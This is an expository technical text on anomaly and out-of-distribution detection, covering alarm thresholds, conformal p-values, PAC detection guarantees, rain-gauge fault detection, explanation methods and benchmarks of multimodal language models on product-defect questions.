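Someone has to choose the score at which a detector raises an alarm. A high AUROC isn't enough to guide this choice, because it doesn't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, and a threshold catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of the normal inputs. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share π of inputs are anomalies, and the detector flags a share d of the anomalies and a share f of the normal inputs, the share of alarms that are right is

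πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This detector would look excellent in a benchmark. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is 99%. At four different thresholds, its results would be:

| Anomalies caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 80 | about 720 | 10% |
| 50 | about 50 | 50% |
| 22 | 2 or 3 | 90% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed anomaly does and how much time people have to check alarms. Dietterich describes two ways to choose one. The designer can limit false alarms to 5% by placing the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of known classes, which requires only familiar data. The designer can instead catch 95% of unknown classes by placing it at the 5th percentile of the unknown classes' scores. This is harder because there is usually no labelled sample of unknown classes.

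### Limiting false alarms with conformal p-values

Conformal p-values make the first approach exact. The biologist sets aside n photographs of known species that the detector did not train on, and scores them. For a new photograph with score s, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

With 199 calibration scores, one of them at least as high as the new score, p = 2/200 = 0.01.

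If she flags every photograph with p ≤ 0.01, a photograph of a known species has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm. The p-value is not the probability that the photograph shows a known species. An ordinary new photograph is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 scores, so it has a 2/200 chance of ranking in the top two. This holds for any detector and any shape of distribution. Even a detector that outputs random numbers has this guarantee, although it would catch only 1% of the unknown animals.

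The ranks are equally likely only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. This is true of independent draws from one distribution, but not of scores from summer calibration photographs and new photographs taken in snow. Known animals in snow could therefore raise far more false alarms than the p-values imply.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 scores and a limit of 5%, the false alarm rate varies around that limit from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) propose adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds with high probability for the user's own calibration set.

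Flagging every p-value up to 0.01 would still produce about 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For m inputs and a limit q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

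Suppose q is 0.1 and ten photographs have p-values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.08 and six values above 0.2. The first three p-values are below their limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The fourth exceeds its limit of 0.04, and the rest exceed theirs, so the procedure flags the first three photographs. Over many batches, the share of alarms that are false averages at most 10%, counting a batch without alarms as zero.

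The original proof of this procedure assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that the limit still holds when the inputs are independent, because sharing the set creates only positive dependence between the p-values.

Detecting rare anomalies requires many calibration scores, because the smallest possible p-value with n scores is 1/(n + 1). In the last row of the table, the detector flags about 25 of 100,000 inputs. With q = 0.1, the p-value limit is 25 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.000025, which takes about 40,000 normal calibration scores to reach.

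### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) developed a method that, unlike conformal p-values, limits the number of unknown animals that the detector misses. Their paper, *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), includes the example of a survey of freshwater insects in which a scientist examines every alarm.

The method needs two samples. One is clean and contains only known classes. The other is an unlabelled mixture, such as the photographs a camera collects in use, in which a share α shows unknown classes. Let F₀(x), F_m(x) and F_a(x) be the shares of known, mixed and unknown inputs that score at or below x. Since the mixture combines the other two groups,

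F_m = (1 − α)F₀ + αF_a

and therefore

F_a = (F_m − (1 − α)F₀) / α

The right-hand side can be estimated without labelled unknown inputs. Suppose α is 0.1 and, at some threshold, F_m is 0.90 and F₀ is 0.95. Then F_a = (0.90 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.45, so the detector misses 45% of unknown inputs at this threshold. To catch 95% of them, the user lowers the threshold until F_a falls to 0.05. The algorithm estimates F₀ and F_m from the two samples and chooses as the threshold the highest observed score at which the estimate of F_a is at most q, the allowed share of missed inputs.

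Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. With α = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in F_m becomes an error of 0.1 in F_a. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the detection rate is at least 1 − q − ε if each sample contains more than

n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 7,900 inputs per sample if half the mixture is unknown, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is.

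The bound is cautious. In a simulation with 10,000 inputs per sample, α = 0.1 and a target of 98%, the method detected 97.5% of unknown inputs on average but also flagged 8.8% of known inputs, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold. With only 100 inputs per sample and α = 0.01, the mixture contained about one unknown input, and the method detected 71% of unknown inputs.

The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested isolation forest on six public tables with a target detection rate of 95%. False alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending mainly on how well the detector separated the classes. The detection rate came very close to 95% on the three tables with the most data.

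### When the share of unknowns is uncertain

The biologist rarely knows α. Overestimating it is safe as long as unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones, so that F₀ is never below F_m. In the example, setting α to 0.2 raises the estimate of F_a from 0.45 to 0.70, so the algorithm chooses a lower threshold than necessary. Setting α to 0.06 lowers the estimate to about 0.12, and the biologist would believe she was catching 88% of unknown animals when she was actually catching 55%.

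However, overestimating α can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues set α 0.002 to 0.010 too high, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

The scores alone can't determine α, the proportion of unknown animals. A mixture with 10% unknown animals has the same scores as one with 20% if half of the unknown animals in the second mixture score just like known ones. Dietterich notes that, under reasonable assumptions, the data can give a value that is very probably below the true α, but the guarantee needs a value above it.

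*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) compared nine estimators of α and found that several gave results good enough to use in practice. Estimating α this way gives up the formal guarantee, but checking a random sample by hand can preserve a version of it. If the biologist examines 200 random photographs and finds 20 unknown animals, she can be 95% confident that α is below 15%.

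The method also assumes that future unknown inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change. This assumption is plausible for insects in a stream but fails if a new species arrives with different scores. Liu and colleagues rule out adversarial settings.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Each of these guarantees controls only one kind of error. Fang, Li and colleagues (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022) ask when an algorithm trained only on known classes can control both. They define a set of possible situations, each with its own known inputs, unknown inputs and share of unknowns. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if, as the training data grow, one algorithm's error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve in each situation, at a guaranteed rate.

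Overlap between known and unknown inputs can make this impossible. Suppose the ears of known animals are spread evenly between 5 and 7 centimetres and those of unknown animals between 6 and 8. Unknown animals make up 10% of the population in one valley and 90% in another. The algorithm has to decide what to do with ears of 6 to 7 centimetres:

| Decision for the overlap | Error if 10% are unknown | Error if 90% are unknown |
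|---|---|---|
| Accept as known | 5% | 45% |
| Reject as unknown | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain only known animals, so they look the same in both valleys and lead to the same rule. Adding more photographs of known animals doesn't change this. Accepting half of the overlap lowers the worst error to 25%, but that is still 20 percentage points above the minimum, and no other split does better in both valleys.

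Fang and colleagues prove that, except for trivial families of classifiers, no algorithm succeeds when every combination of known and unknown distributions is possible. Even if the known and unknown distributions don't overlap, an algorithm can fail because its family of classifiers is too limited. Suppose known species have ears of 5 to 6 or 8 to 9 centimetres, and unknown species have ears of about 7. A classifier that can accept only one continuous range must either accept the unknown species or reject one of the known groups. The better choice again depends on how common the unknown species are.

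They also identify restrictions that make detection learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If known and unknown inputs never overlap, a sufficiently flexible classifier can eventually memorise every known input and reject the rest.
- **Finitely many possible distributions of known inputs.** For each one, there must also be a single classifier that is close to the best on known inputs and on unknown inputs, whichever unknown inputs occur.
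- **Bounded densities.** Known and unknown inputs together must have a density within fixed limits relative to a reference distribution, and a suitably limited family must contain a classifier that makes no errors.

The first restriction technically covers digital images, but there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images, so memorising them is infeasible. The results are most useful for showing which assumptions a claim of general detection needs. Liu and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by using extra information (the unlabelled mixture and a limit on α) and by leaving the false alarm rate uncontrolled.

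### Detection delay and blocked rain gauges

With a stream of data, a user can also wait for more evidence, and a wildlife camera system can similarly test a run of photographs for a change. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) examined the drawbacks of waiting when dust or debris blocks a rain gauge. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so no threshold on the reading can reveal the fault. The detector has to compare each gauge with others nearby, but rain can fall on one station while another a few kilometres away stays dry.

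Suppose it rains in a region every fifth day, and a working gauge misses the rain on 10% of those days. Raising an alarm after one miss would cause about seven false alarms a year. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces this to about one false alarm in 15 years, if the misses are independent. However, a blocked gauge then goes unreported for 10 to 15 days, or much longer if the dry season begins.

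AUROC would treat each day as a separate case, but a network manager sends a technician after the first alarm. Tematelewo therefore measured the average delay in detecting a fault, the share of faults missed and the share of alarms that were false, counting any alarm raised before the fault began as false. The study used records from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO) stations in Kenya. It simulated blockages by replacing a gauge's readings with zeros from a chosen date until the end of the year.

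Three of the methods were:

- **Median filter:** counts a day as suspicious if the gauge reports zero while the median of its neighbours is above zero.
- **Kernel regression:** predicts the rainfall from an average of the other stations, giving nearby ones more weight.
- **Conditional mixture model:** uses up to five nearby stations to predict whether it rained and how much.

With 5% of gauges blocked and 5% of faults missed, the lowest shares of false alarms, in per cent, were:

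| Average delay | Oklahoma: median | Oklahoma: kernel | Oklahoma: mixture | Kenya: median | Kenya: kernel | Kenya: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 65 | 50 | 15 | 97 | 78 | none |
| 30 days | 22 | 3 | 0 | 87 | 45 | 15 |
| 60 days | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 7 |

"None" means no setting met the conditions. Tematelewo attributes the weaker results in Kenya to fewer stations and less frequent, more local rain. TAHMO's existing check against satellite data takes 90 days, so even a 30-day delay would be a large improvement.

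The mixture model performs best in the table, but it often can't run. It needs at least a year of past data from each station and its neighbours, which about half of TAHMO's stations lack. It also needs a reading from every chosen neighbour, and on a typical day more than half of the models are missing one.

### When neighbouring gauges fail together

A dust storm can block several neighbouring gauges at once. If more than half of a gauge's neighbours report zero because they are blocked, the median filter treats a rainy day as dry and misses the fault. Nearest-neighbour detectors have the same problem, called masking, in tables of measurements.

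Clusters of faulty gauges surrounded by working ones were easier to detect than Tematelewo expected. In Oklahoma, kernel regression and a Gaussian model of the whole network detected interior clusters of eight, while the mixture model failed once clusters had more than five gauges, the number of neighbours it uses. Clusters at the edge of a network were generally harder to detect because they have working gauges on only some sides.

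Tematelewo's remedy is to diagnose all the gauges together. Each gauge j starts with a trust weight θ_j of 1. In the kernel version, the predicted rainfall at gauge i is

μ_i = Σ θ_j κ(i, j) x_j / Σ θ_j κ(i, j)

where x_j is the reading at gauge j and κ(i, j) is larger for closer gauges. The method lowers the trust weight of any gauge whose reading is improbable given its prediction, then predicts again. Gauges on the rim of a cluster lose trust first, because they have working neighbours. The gauges further inside then depend less on the rim and more on working gauges beyond it.

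Suppose a blocked gauge has two blocked neighbours with κ = 1 and a working one with κ = 0.5 that reports 20 millimetres. The first prediction is 10/2.5 = 4 millimetres. If the blocked neighbours' trust weights fall to 0.6, the lowest value the published settings allow, the prediction rises to 10/1.7, or 5.9 millimetres, and a reading of zero looks more anomalous.

For interior clusters of eight in Oklahoma, a Gaussian version of this method had an average delay of 42 days, compared with 54 for the ordinary Gaussian model and 74 for kernel regression. These delays are with 5% of faults missed and a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

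It isn't clear what the 10% false alarm rate refers to. In one chapter, Tematelewo defines the rate as the share of alarms that are false, and in the next as the share of working stations with a false alarm. Yet it reports identical delays for the older methods under both definitions. With 8 of 81 gauges blocked, a 10% rate under the second definition would mean about seven false alarms, almost as many as the correct alarms.

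In Kenya, only the Gaussian version detected clusters of three at the edge of the network while missing at most 5% of faults and keeping the false alarm rate to at most 20%. Detection took 74 days on average. No method met those limits for clusters of four or five. For gauges near the border, Tematelewo suggests using stations in Tanzania and Uganda as additional neighbours.

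## Explaining why an input was flagged

A technician who gets an alarm about a rain gauge knows where to check for a blockage, but a fraud analyst who gets one about a card payment may see only a high score and forty columns of data. The explanation people need depends on their job. The fraud analyst needs to know which parts of the input raised the score, so that the investigation can start there. A factory inspector needs to know what kind of anomaly it is, since a scratch and a missing screw have different causes. A model developer may want to know what change would make the detector treat the input as normal. If slightly brightening a photograph clears the alarm, the detector was probably responding to the lighting.

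Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover why the data are abnormal or why the detector flagged them. According to *PARs* (2023), most explanation methods that work with any detector explain the abnormality. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, argue that an explanation should show why the detector in use flagged the input. Suppose a detector flags a fraudulent payment because of its unusual currency, but the real sign of fraud is the delivery address. An explanation that names only the currency gives the developer the information they need, but the analyst needs to know about the address.

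### Outlying subspaces and rules

Data miners often explain a flagged row by its outlying subspace, a small set of columns in which the row differs most from normal rows. If two thermometers normally agree, readings of 10 and 20 degrees are odd only as a pair, so the outlying subspace contains both thermometers' columns.

Finding the best subspace takes a lot of computation because d columns have 2^d − 1 possible subsets. Ten columns have 1,023, and forty have about 1.1 trillion. *PARs* describes SOAM, a 2023 method that fits one model to the whole table and can then quickly compute an outlier score for any subset. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) describes another approach, which measures how well a classifier can separate the flagged row from normal ones. It then uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, to keep only a few columns.

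A rule specifies values as well as columns. The boxes of an isolation forest are rules, such as "voltage below 11 and temperature above 25". *PARs* uses association rules, which have the form "if A, then B". For example, if nearly all rows recorded at night have a light reading below 5, a night row with a reading of 300 breaks the rule. One rule can also cover several anomalies, as in *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (2017). "Sett temperature above 11" would describe all three readings from the faulty logger in the badger sett.

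*PANDA* describes each row both by its raw values and by terms the user has defined, which might include "freezing" or "low battery". It looks for anomalies using each type of description and compares the results. An anomaly that shows up in the user's terms is easier to explain, while one that shows up only in the raw values may mean that the user's vocabulary lacks a useful term.

### Counterfactuals

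A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have prevented the alarm. *DCFO* (2025) applies this idea to density-based outlier detection. The sett's faulty reading of 11.4 degrees had a local outlier factor score of 7. For a reading x slightly above the normal ones, the score is (x − 10.35)/0.15. If the detector flags scores above 2, the counterfactual is 10.65 degrees, the highest reading that would not have been flagged.

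From this, the biologist learns that the reading was 0.75 degrees too high for the detector to accept, but not what the true temperature was. When a row has many columns, there may be many changes that would stop it from being flagged. Some are useless as advice, such as lowering a customer's age.

### Sequential feature explanations

A fraud that a detector ranks first will still be missed if the analyst doesn't recognise it among hundreds of columns of data. If the detector passes on 90% of frauds and the analyst recognises 80% of those, together they catch 72%.

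Siddiqui and colleagues propose revealing one column at a time, starting with the most suspicious, until the analyst can decide whether the input is an anomaly. They measure an explanation by its minimum feature prefix, the number of columns it must reveal before the analyst recognises a true anomaly.

Suppose a camera logs the air temperature, the temperature inside its case, the battery voltage and the time since the last trigger. The biologist rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The columns are normally distributed. The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, and the other columns are independent. In the flagged row, the air temperature is 1.5, the case temperature −1.0, the voltage −1.2 and the time 0.5.

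The independent marginal method sorts the columns by the density of each value alone. These densities are 0.13 for the air temperature, 0.19 for the voltage, 0.24 for the case temperature and 0.35 for the time. The sequential marginal method also starts with the air temperature, but then adds whichever column gives the lowest *joint* density with those already chosen. It picks the case temperature next, because warm air around a cold case is extremely rare.

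To see how quickly each order convinces an analyst, suppose she considers "normal" and "anomalous" equally likely at first, and expects anomalies to be spread evenly between −5 and 5 in every column. After i columns with joint density f, her probability that the row is normal is f/(f + 0.1^i):

| Columns revealed | Independent order: air, voltage, case, time | Sequential order: air, case, voltage, time |
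|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If she needs this probability to fall to 20%, the minimum feature prefix is 3 for the independent order and 2 for the sequential one. The rescaling matters because storing the voltage in millivolts would divide its density by 1,000 and move it to the front of both orders.

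Two other methods, both called dropout, hide a column and measure how much more normal the rest of the row looks. In this example, hiding either temperature makes the row look ordinary, so the independent version of dropout ranks both temperatures first. But if both thermometers read an implausible 60 degrees, hiding one would change little, because the other would still make the row look abnormal.

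Siddiqui and colleagues tested the four methods on more than 10,000 benchmarks they derived from seven public datasets with 3 to 11 columns. In place of human analysts, they used random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. They trained a separate forest on the true labels for each subset of columns, so that one of the forests could give the probability that a row was normal based on whichever columns an explanation had revealed. The simulated analyst recognised an anomaly when this probability fell to a threshold, and the researchers averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

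All four methods beat a random order, often by a wide margin. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout and were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. Considering columns jointly barely helped, probably because one well-chosen column was usually enough. When the researchers replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential marginal method often beat the independent one and nearly matched the best possible choice on all but one dataset. Considering columns jointly may therefore help more with better detectors. On network intrusion data with 41 columns, both marginal methods needed to reveal only about one column on average, although Dietterich and colleagues call that dataset easy.

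The minimum feature prefix is measured only on true anomalies, while in practice most alarms may be false. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not help an analyst clear a normal row more quickly. The explanations could even do harm, because showing the most suspicious column first makes a harmless payment look as bad as possible. Dietterich and colleagues describe the goal of an explanation as persuading the expert that the candidate is real. The simulated analysts had also learned from labelled anomalies, which a person facing a new kind of fraud doesn't have.

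### Anomaly maps and Clever Hans detectors

For images, the usual explanation is an anomaly map, which shows how much each region contributed to the score. PatchCore produces one directly, since it scores every patch. Other detectors give only one score for the whole image, so the user needs an attribution method to divide it among the pixels.

Attribution is easy for an autoencoder because its reconstruction error is a sum with one term per pixel or sensor reading. These terms show exactly how much each input contributes to the score, but not necessarily which input is faulty. When two thermometers that should agree read 10 and 20 degrees, each contributes half of the error, even if only one is faulty.

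Attribution can also show that a detector is right for the wrong reason. Ruff and colleagues applied it to a kernel density estimator that had flagged a photograph of wood with a liquid stain. The score came mainly from the vertical grain throughout the image, not from the stain. They call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's unintended reactions. AUROC can't reveal the problem as long as stained wood still gets higher scores than unstained wood. The detector could fail on wood with a different grain.

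*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a similar case. The researchers trained a detector with ImageNet photographs as normal data and photographs of horses as anomalies. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark in the lower left corner, and in some of these the map highlighted the watermark instead of the horse. The detector also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

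*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the explanations of several detectors with pixel-level outlines of the true defects. All the detectors relied on the wrong evidence in at least some cases, but in different ways. Combining them reduced this problem and improved the results, presumably because their errors partly cancelled out.

When an attribution map doesn't match the defect, either the detector or the attribution method could be at fault. To check whether the detector used a stain on a piece of wood, for example, a developer can replace the stain with clean wood in a copy of the image. If the score barely changes, the detector was not using the stain. Dietterich and Guyer used blurred objects for this kind of test, and Anthony and colleagues used recoloured marks.

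### Explanations in terms of concepts

A list of columns is useful to an analyst because the columns have names, unlike the entries of a classifier's feature vector. A fraud alarm also goes to a person, while an OOD detector may simply make the classifier abstain. OOD researchers may therefore have had less reason than data miners to work on explanations, and found the work harder.

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) suggests that pixel maps may not be the most intuitive explanation, and uses high-level concepts instead. In its example, a classifier labelled a set of images "dolphin", and the energy score flagged some of them as unfamiliar. Familiar images with the same label should have similar concept scores, so a user can compare a flagged image's scores with the usual pattern. The comparison can also help the user understand a false alarm.

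For the wildlife classifier, photographs of foxes might typically score 0.9 for pointed ears, 0.8 for a bushy tail and 0.9 for red fur. A raccoon dog labelled "fox" might score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The biologist would learn that the animal has a fox's tail but not a fox's ears or colour. The explanation would omit its dark face mask unless the method had a concept for it. The familiarity hypothesis describes the same limitation in the detector itself.

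Some methods called interpretable help developers see what a classifier has learned about a class, such as foxes, but don't explain why it rejected a particular photograph. *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025), for example, trains a classifier together with a generator that draws images the classifier would assign to each class. Early in training the images are noise, and later they resemble typical members of the class.

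### Descriptions from language models

Multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, can name and describe a defect in words. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMAD*, tested them with 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of products. Five kinds of question concern the defect: whether there is one, its type, its location, its appearance and its likely effect. Two more concern the product itself. In the standard test, the model also receives one normal image for comparison. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ADClaw*, report newer results on the same benchmark. These are some of the accuracies from both, in per cent:

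| | Is there a defect? | Where is it? | What does it look like? | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 55.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| ADClaw | 75.0 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 82.1 |
| Ordinary people | 86.9 | 85.6 | 71.3 | 78.7 |
| Experts | 95.2 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |

GPT-5-mini did better than ordinary people on questions about a defect's appearance, but far worse on questions about whether there was a defect. A question about appearance implies that a defect exists and includes possible answers. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can inspect products. The human figures are rough because they come from only eight people and 177 examples.

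ADClaw is an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that averaged 76.1% on its own. The agent writes and runs code to test each suspected defect. In one example, it suspected a missing screw, found that all the parts were present, and then identified a broken washer. With a limit of 12 steps, it took an average of 31 seconds per image.

Larger models have also improved, although they were tested on different parts of the benchmark. *AnomalyClaw* (2026) reports an average of 76.2% for GPT-5.5 on a sample of 500 images, and 79.2% with tools. In *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026), Gemini 3 averaged 89.3% on images from MVTec and 82.3% on those from VisA, another inspection dataset. Neither figure includes MMAD's images of supermarket goods.

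Training a model to explain defects can make it worse at finding them. In *InspectorGPT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step about the differences between a normal image and the image under inspection. Its accuracy on whether there was a defect fell from 70.5% to 69.6%, while its average on the other six kinds of question rose from 72.5% to 84.7%. OmniAD and JUDO, two other specialised models built on the same base, also scored lower than the base model on whether there was a defect. Chen and colleagues then trained a second copy to outline defects pixel by pixel and blended the weights of the two copies. The blended model scored 73.9% on whether there was a defect and 83.8% on the other questions.

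Multiple-choice questions also make locating a defect easier than it would be in a factory. When models had to draw a box around the defect instead, *AD-Copilot* (2026) found an accuracy of only 38.6%, even though a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least a tenth of their combined area.

Giving the language model an anomaly map can make it less accurate at detecting defects. When Jiang and colleagues drew a box around the region PatchCore had marked, InternVL2-40B's accuracy on whether there was a defect fell by 9.6 points. PatchCore also produces maps for normal images, so its boxes led the model to report defects that were not there. Boxes around the true defects raised accuracy by 10.1 points.

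In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models questions without answer options, which is closer to how an inspector would use such a system. GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers that people had checked. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.7 on these questions, after answering 93.8% of their multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-5 Nano averaged 2.7, after answering 82.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. All the models they tested this way, including four smaller ones that could run inside a factory, scored lower on defects in specialised objects such as circuit boards than on defects in everyday objects.

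The wording of a question can also change the diagnosis. One small model correctly identified exposed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but described the insulation as intact when asked to confirm that the same cable had no major defects. An inspector who expects a part to be sound could therefore phrase the question that way and get a fluent but wrong explanation.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

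An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the score, and useful if it helps someone make a better decision. The map of the wood grain may be faithful, but it would send an inspector to the wrong part of the board. It is still very useful to the developer, because it reveals the fault in the detector. A map that always outlined the stain would help the inspector but hide that fault from the developer.

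Faithfulness is especially hard to judge in written explanations. *MMR-AD* (2026) generated reasoning texts for training by showing a language model each defect inside a red box and telling it not to mention the hint. It kept a text if the region in the final answer matched the true one. This checks the location but not the reasoning, which the model wrote after seeing the answer. A model trained on such texts may learn to write plausible inspection reports without learning how to find defects.

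ADClaw settles its decision and the defect's location before it writes an explanation. The explanation identifies the measurements behind the decision and the rules or normal images used for comparison. An inspector can check those measurements even if the surrounding text is unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested the accuracy of the answers but not whether the explanations helped anyone.

Other experiments involving people also don't measure how useful explanations are. Jiang and colleagues had people answer the same questions as the models, and Arunan and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers to check GPT-5's grading. A direct test would give inspectors the same alarms with and without explanations, and compare how often and how quickly they reached the right decision. It would need to include false alarms, since an explanation that makes every alarm more convincing would do well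 on a set containing only real defects.

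## Discarding, abstaining and asking a person

An inspector who understands why a detector flagged a part still has to decide what to do with it, and the biologist has to make the same decision about her photographs and camera logs. She can discard a reading, have the classifier leave an animal unlabeled, or look at the case herself. None of these responses changes the list of species the classifier can identify.

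### Discarding outliers and limiting their influence

Suppose the biologist wants the average temperature of the badger sett, and a failing logger adds a reading of 60 degrees to the five correct ones between 10.0 and 10.4. The mean jumps from 10.2 to 18.5. She can delete the faulty reading or use a robust estimator such as the median, which a few bad values can't move far. The median of all six readings is 10.25.

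The Huber estimator gives full weight to readings within a chosen distance of the current estimate. A reading farther away gets a weight equal to the chosen distance divided by its actual distance. The calculation updates the weights and the estimate in turn until both settle. With a chosen distance of 1 degree, the estimate settles at 10.4, and the reading of 60 has a weight of about 0.02.

Dietterich describes a version for whole distributions. An ordinary kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training row and averages the bumps, which amounts to minimising a squared error. Replacing the squared error with a measure that grows more slowly gives isolated rows less weight, so anomalies in the training data distort the estimate less.

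Both approaches suit a user who wants to describe the bulk of the data and has reason to think the odd value has an unrelated cause. A badger sett can't reach 60 degrees, so she can learn only about the logger from that reading. But suppose a bank records 999 payments of 20 dollars and one of 30,000 dollars from an honest customer buying a car. Deleting the large payment as an outlier lowers the calculated total spending from 49,980 dollars to 19,980, an error of 60%.

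In science, an outlier may be a discovery. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *SNAD*, recall that the US Vela satellites, built to detect secret nuclear tests, discovered gamma-ray bursts in the late 1960s. A filter that kept only signals resembling a nuclear explosion would have discarded the bursts.

Their own project, SNAD, searches data from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope survey that photographs the sky repeatedly and sends astronomers automated alerts about changes. Some of the supernova candidates that SNAD found had never appeared in the official alerts. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues don't say why the alerts missed them, so this isn't a clear case of someone deleting outliers. But nobody could have found the candidates later if the measurements hadn't been kept.

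Most outliers in such data are worth discarding. In one SNAD study, 68% of the outliers that experts examined were artefacts, such as processing errors. But discarding every outlier would also have lost the other 32%, so the team trained a classifier on labelled artefacts and gave its output to the anomaly detector as an extra feature. This left far fewer artefacts among the outliers in regions where artefacts were common. Unusual objects that don't look like known errors can then stay among the outliers.

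### Abstaining when known classes are hard to tell apart

A classifier can also decline to answer. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so, for machines that read printed characters. Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label 0 and a rejection c. If the most probable class has probability p_max, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Rejecting is cheaper if

1 − p_max > c, or p_max < 1 − c

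If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should reject any photograph whose top probability is below 0.8. A photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for "fox" and 0.3 for "badger" has an expected loss of 0.3 if the classifier labels it "fox" and 0.2 if the classifier rejects it. When some mistakes are worse than others, the classifier should instead reject a photograph if c, the loss for a rejection, is lower than the expected loss of every label.

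Researchers call this selective classification. They describe it by coverage, the share of inputs that receive a label, and selective risk, the error rate among those inputs. Suppose a classifier would mislabel 14 of 100 photographs. If it rejects 20 of them and mislabels 4 of the other 80, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. If each error counts as 1 and each rejection as c = 0.2, the total loss falls from 14 to 4 + 20 × 0.2 = 8.

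Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. If a network is right 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, the biologist will accept labels she should have rejected. She can correct this using labelled photographs of known species, but the correction doesn't extend to unknown species. Softmax probabilities are conditional on the animal belonging to a known class. The probability that the label is right is

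P(fox | x) = P(fox | x, known) × P(known | x)

and the classifier supplies only the first factor. These examples use a threshold of 0.8:

| Photograph | Top probability, if known | Probability of being known | Probability that the label is right | Chow's rule on the classifier's output | Chow's rule on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fox | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | Label | Label |
| Fox or badger at dusk | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 | Reject | Reject |
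| Raccoon dog | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Label | Reject |
| Oddly coloured fox | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | Label | Reject |

The rule handles the animal at dusk correctly, because the doubt is between two known species, but it gives the raccoon dog a confident wrong label. Unknown animals tend to get lower top probabilities, so some will fall below the threshold, but Chow's derivation doesn't guarantee this.

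Dietterich treats the two problems separately for this reason. A classifier models the probability of a label given the input, while anomaly detection needs the probability of the input itself. Even that isn't enough to calculate the missing factor. If α is the share of unknown animals, and p₀ and p_a are the densities of known and unknown inputs, Bayes' rule gives

P(known | x) = (1 − α)p₀(x) / [(1 − α)p₀(x) + αp_a(x)]

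With α = 0.1, an image 81 times as likely among unknown animals as among known ones has a 10% probability of being known. The biologist can estimate p₀ from her training data but has to make an assumption about p_a. In practice she would probably use two thresholds, one on the top probability and one on an anomaly score.

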